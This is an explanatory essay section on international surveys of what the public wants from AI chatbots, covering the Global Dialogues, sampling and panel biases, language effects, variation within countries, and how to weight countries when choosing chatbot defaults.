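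Groups of 100 white Americans made better choices for the whole population than mixed groups did, but worse ones for non-white participants. This is probably because most of the sample was white, so an all-white group gave a more precise estimate of the majority's preferences. A company that checked only average satisfaction would see the improvement but not that non-white participants were worse off.

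No model was close to being everyone's favorite, even within one country. The most popular model in the American sample had a 45% chance of being a person's first choice when it appeared with three others, compared with 25% if people had chosen at random. Most Americans therefore preferred another model, although some of these choices would probably have changed on another day.

### Global Dialogues

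The Collective Intelligence Project, which helped run Anthropic's Polis vote, has asked people around the world about AI every other month. It recruits participants for these *Global Dialogues* through Prolific and uses Remesh, a platform where they write their own answers and vote on other people's. The *2025 Global Dialogues Index* combines seven rounds with more than 6,000 people from 70 countries. In the pooled results, 54% found AI companions acceptable for lonely people, but only 17% found AI romantic partners acceptable. These results are consistent with those of the 2023 Meta–Stanford forum, where large majorities in four other samples wanted chatbots to stick to friendly companionship.

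The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* describes the sixth round, which covered AI agents that act on a person's behalf. The eighth round asked 1,041 people in 64 countries about the wealth that AI might create. This is a question about economic policy, not about how AI should behave, but it still shows what a global sample can reveal. The project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports that 52% preferred a society with guaranteed jobs and 39% preferred one with guaranteed incomes. Jobs led clearly in Africa, Asia, Europe and South America, but only by 47% to 41% in North America.

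People's reasons differed more by region than this conclusion did. Overall, the most popular reason for sharing AI's wealth was that AI is built on shared human knowledge (46%). In the Middle East and North Africa, however, half of the participants saw sharing as compensation for lost jobs. Compensation also led in Europe, by 41% to 39%, but with samples of this size, a two-point lead could easily be chance.

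Results for single countries would be almost meaningless. With 1,041 people in 64 countries, the average country has about 16 participants, which gives a margin of error of roughly 25 points in either direction. The organizers acknowledge that the eighth round is not nationally representative and only gives an overview of regional patterns. They are less careful in their 2025 index, where they describe the participants as "a representative sample of the globe".

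Two-thirds of the participants in the eighth round were under 35, and 98% encountered AI at least weekly. The project measures how closely each sample matches the world's population with an index from *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2025). The index uses total variation distance, half the sum of the gaps between each group's share of the sample and its share of the population. If 40% of the relevant population were under 35, a sample with 67% would have a distance of 0.27 on age, meaning that 27% of the participants would have to be replaced by older people to match. Hadfield works for the Collective Intelligence Project and Konya for Remesh, so the index comes from the organizations that run the dialogues, but its formula is public. Its main limitation is that a sample could match the world perfectly on age, gender and country and still consist of people who like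 AI more than other people in their countries do.

### Who takes part

Most of these studies use opt-in panels, whose members volunteer to answer surveys, usually for money. The main alternative is to invite randomly selected people to join, as Pew Research Center does for its American Trends Panel. In March 2025, 89% of the panel members Pew contacted completed a survey, but the response rate was 3% when counting everyone who had declined to join or had dropped out earlier. Random selection prevents enthusiasts from signing themselves up, but most of the people selected still don't take part.

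The language of a survey also affects who takes part. PRISM accepted only people who could speak English. OpenAI's 2025 survey required participants to read English, though they could explain their rankings in their own language. About a third of them lived in the United States. People in Chile or Japan who can comfortably read chatbot replies in English are probably more educated and more exposed to American culture than others in their country, so sampling only them would tend to make countries look more similar than they are.

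Behavioral Scientist's *Helping Scientists Take Their Research Global* reports that some Turkish members of Besample, an online panel, turned down studies in English because they found the lack of a translation disrespectful. In Kazakhstan, people dropped out when they reached a consent form in dense legal English. These observations come from Besample itself, which benefits if researchers worry about such problems, but researchers could easily check them by offering the same study in two languages.

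Panels also differ in how carefully their members answer. *From WEIRD to GREAT?* found that participants on Besample and Toloka, which recruit largely outside the West, failed more attention checks than those on platforms such as Prolific. Mistaken answers shrink a majority, so a difference in error rates alone can make two countries appear to disagree. If 80% of people in both countries support a rule, but 5% of one sample and 20% of the other mistakenly give the opposite answer, the surveys will show 77% and 68% support.

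The teams that OpenAI funded to collect public views struggled to reach people who are rarely online. Online recruits tended to be keener on AI, so including the missing people would probably have lowered the ratings. A team from the news site Rappler held discussions in person in the Philippines, but speech recognition software transcribed Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon poorly. Even when people who are rarely online take part, such errors could distort the record of what they said.

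The most direct way to measure these effects would be to ask two kinds of sample in one country the same questions about AI behavior at the same time. Kirk and colleagues made a less direct comparison by applying their ranking method to votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare models. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than on the website, and some open models did better. The participants may be part of the reason, but the topics also differed. Visitors to the website asked more about coding and other practical tasks, while PRISM encouraged conversations about values and controversy.

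### Variation within countries

Average opinion can differ noticeably between countries even when nationality is a poor predictor of any one person's answer. Suppose support for a rule is 40%, 45%, 50%, 55% and 60% in five countries of equal size. The range is 20 points, but nationality accounts for only 2% of the variation in individual answers. Someone who guessed each person's answer from the majority view in their country would be right 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

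A company that wants to adapt its chatbot to local tastes could set a separate default for each country. In the example, this would follow the majority in the two countries at 40% and 45% as well as in the two at 55% and 60%, but it would still go against 40% to 50% of the people in every country. Letting users choose would help more of them, provided that their choices reflect fairly stable preferences.

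Nationality can also matter less than the details of a proposal. At the 2023 forum, ratings of humanlike chatbots depended more on whether users would know they were talking to a chatbot than on the participants' country.

Results are most consistent on broad questions. People in all four countries at the forum wanted chatbots to disclose that they are machines, and the Moral Machine's country clusters mostly favored the same sides. Results vary more on how much a consideration should count, such as age in an accident, and on which of several decent replies is best. We can't tell from the available comparisons whether people in different countries want different behavior from chatbots on religion, abortion and politics, because Zhang and colleagues avoided these subjects and the participants in PRISM didn't all discuss the same ones.

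### One target or several

Preferences can differ between countries and still be stable within each one. If 70% of people in one country and 40% in another support a rule, and both figures stay the same across repeated surveys and different formats, each country has a stable preference, though the two countries don't share one.

A worldwide figure would then depend on how much each country counts. Suppose the first country has three times as many people as the second. Support is 55% if the two countries count equally and 62.5% if all people count equally. If a chatbot has three times as many users in the second country and each user counts equally, support is 47.5%, which is no longer a majority. People's opinions are the same in all three cases. We can't use a survey to find the right weighting, because that is a decision about who should have a say.

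It is also unclear how stable the differences between countries are, since the Moral Machine, PRISM and Zhang and colleagues' survey each provide only one snapshot. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses surveys by the polling company Ipsos in 30 countries, notes that optimism about AI rose unevenly across countries between 2022 and 2025, so some gaps between them must have changed within three years. If preferences about chatbot behavior shift in the same way, a company with national defaults would have to keep measuring them.

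OpenAI acknowledges that no single default will satisfy everyone, and suggests future work could define several defaults for different value systems. Several defaults would work for things like tone or how much religious context a reply includes. They would work less well for rules that protect other people, such as rules on writing political messages aimed at a particular voter, because the voter doesn't choose the sender's settings. When such messages cross a border, the company has to decide which country's preference applies.
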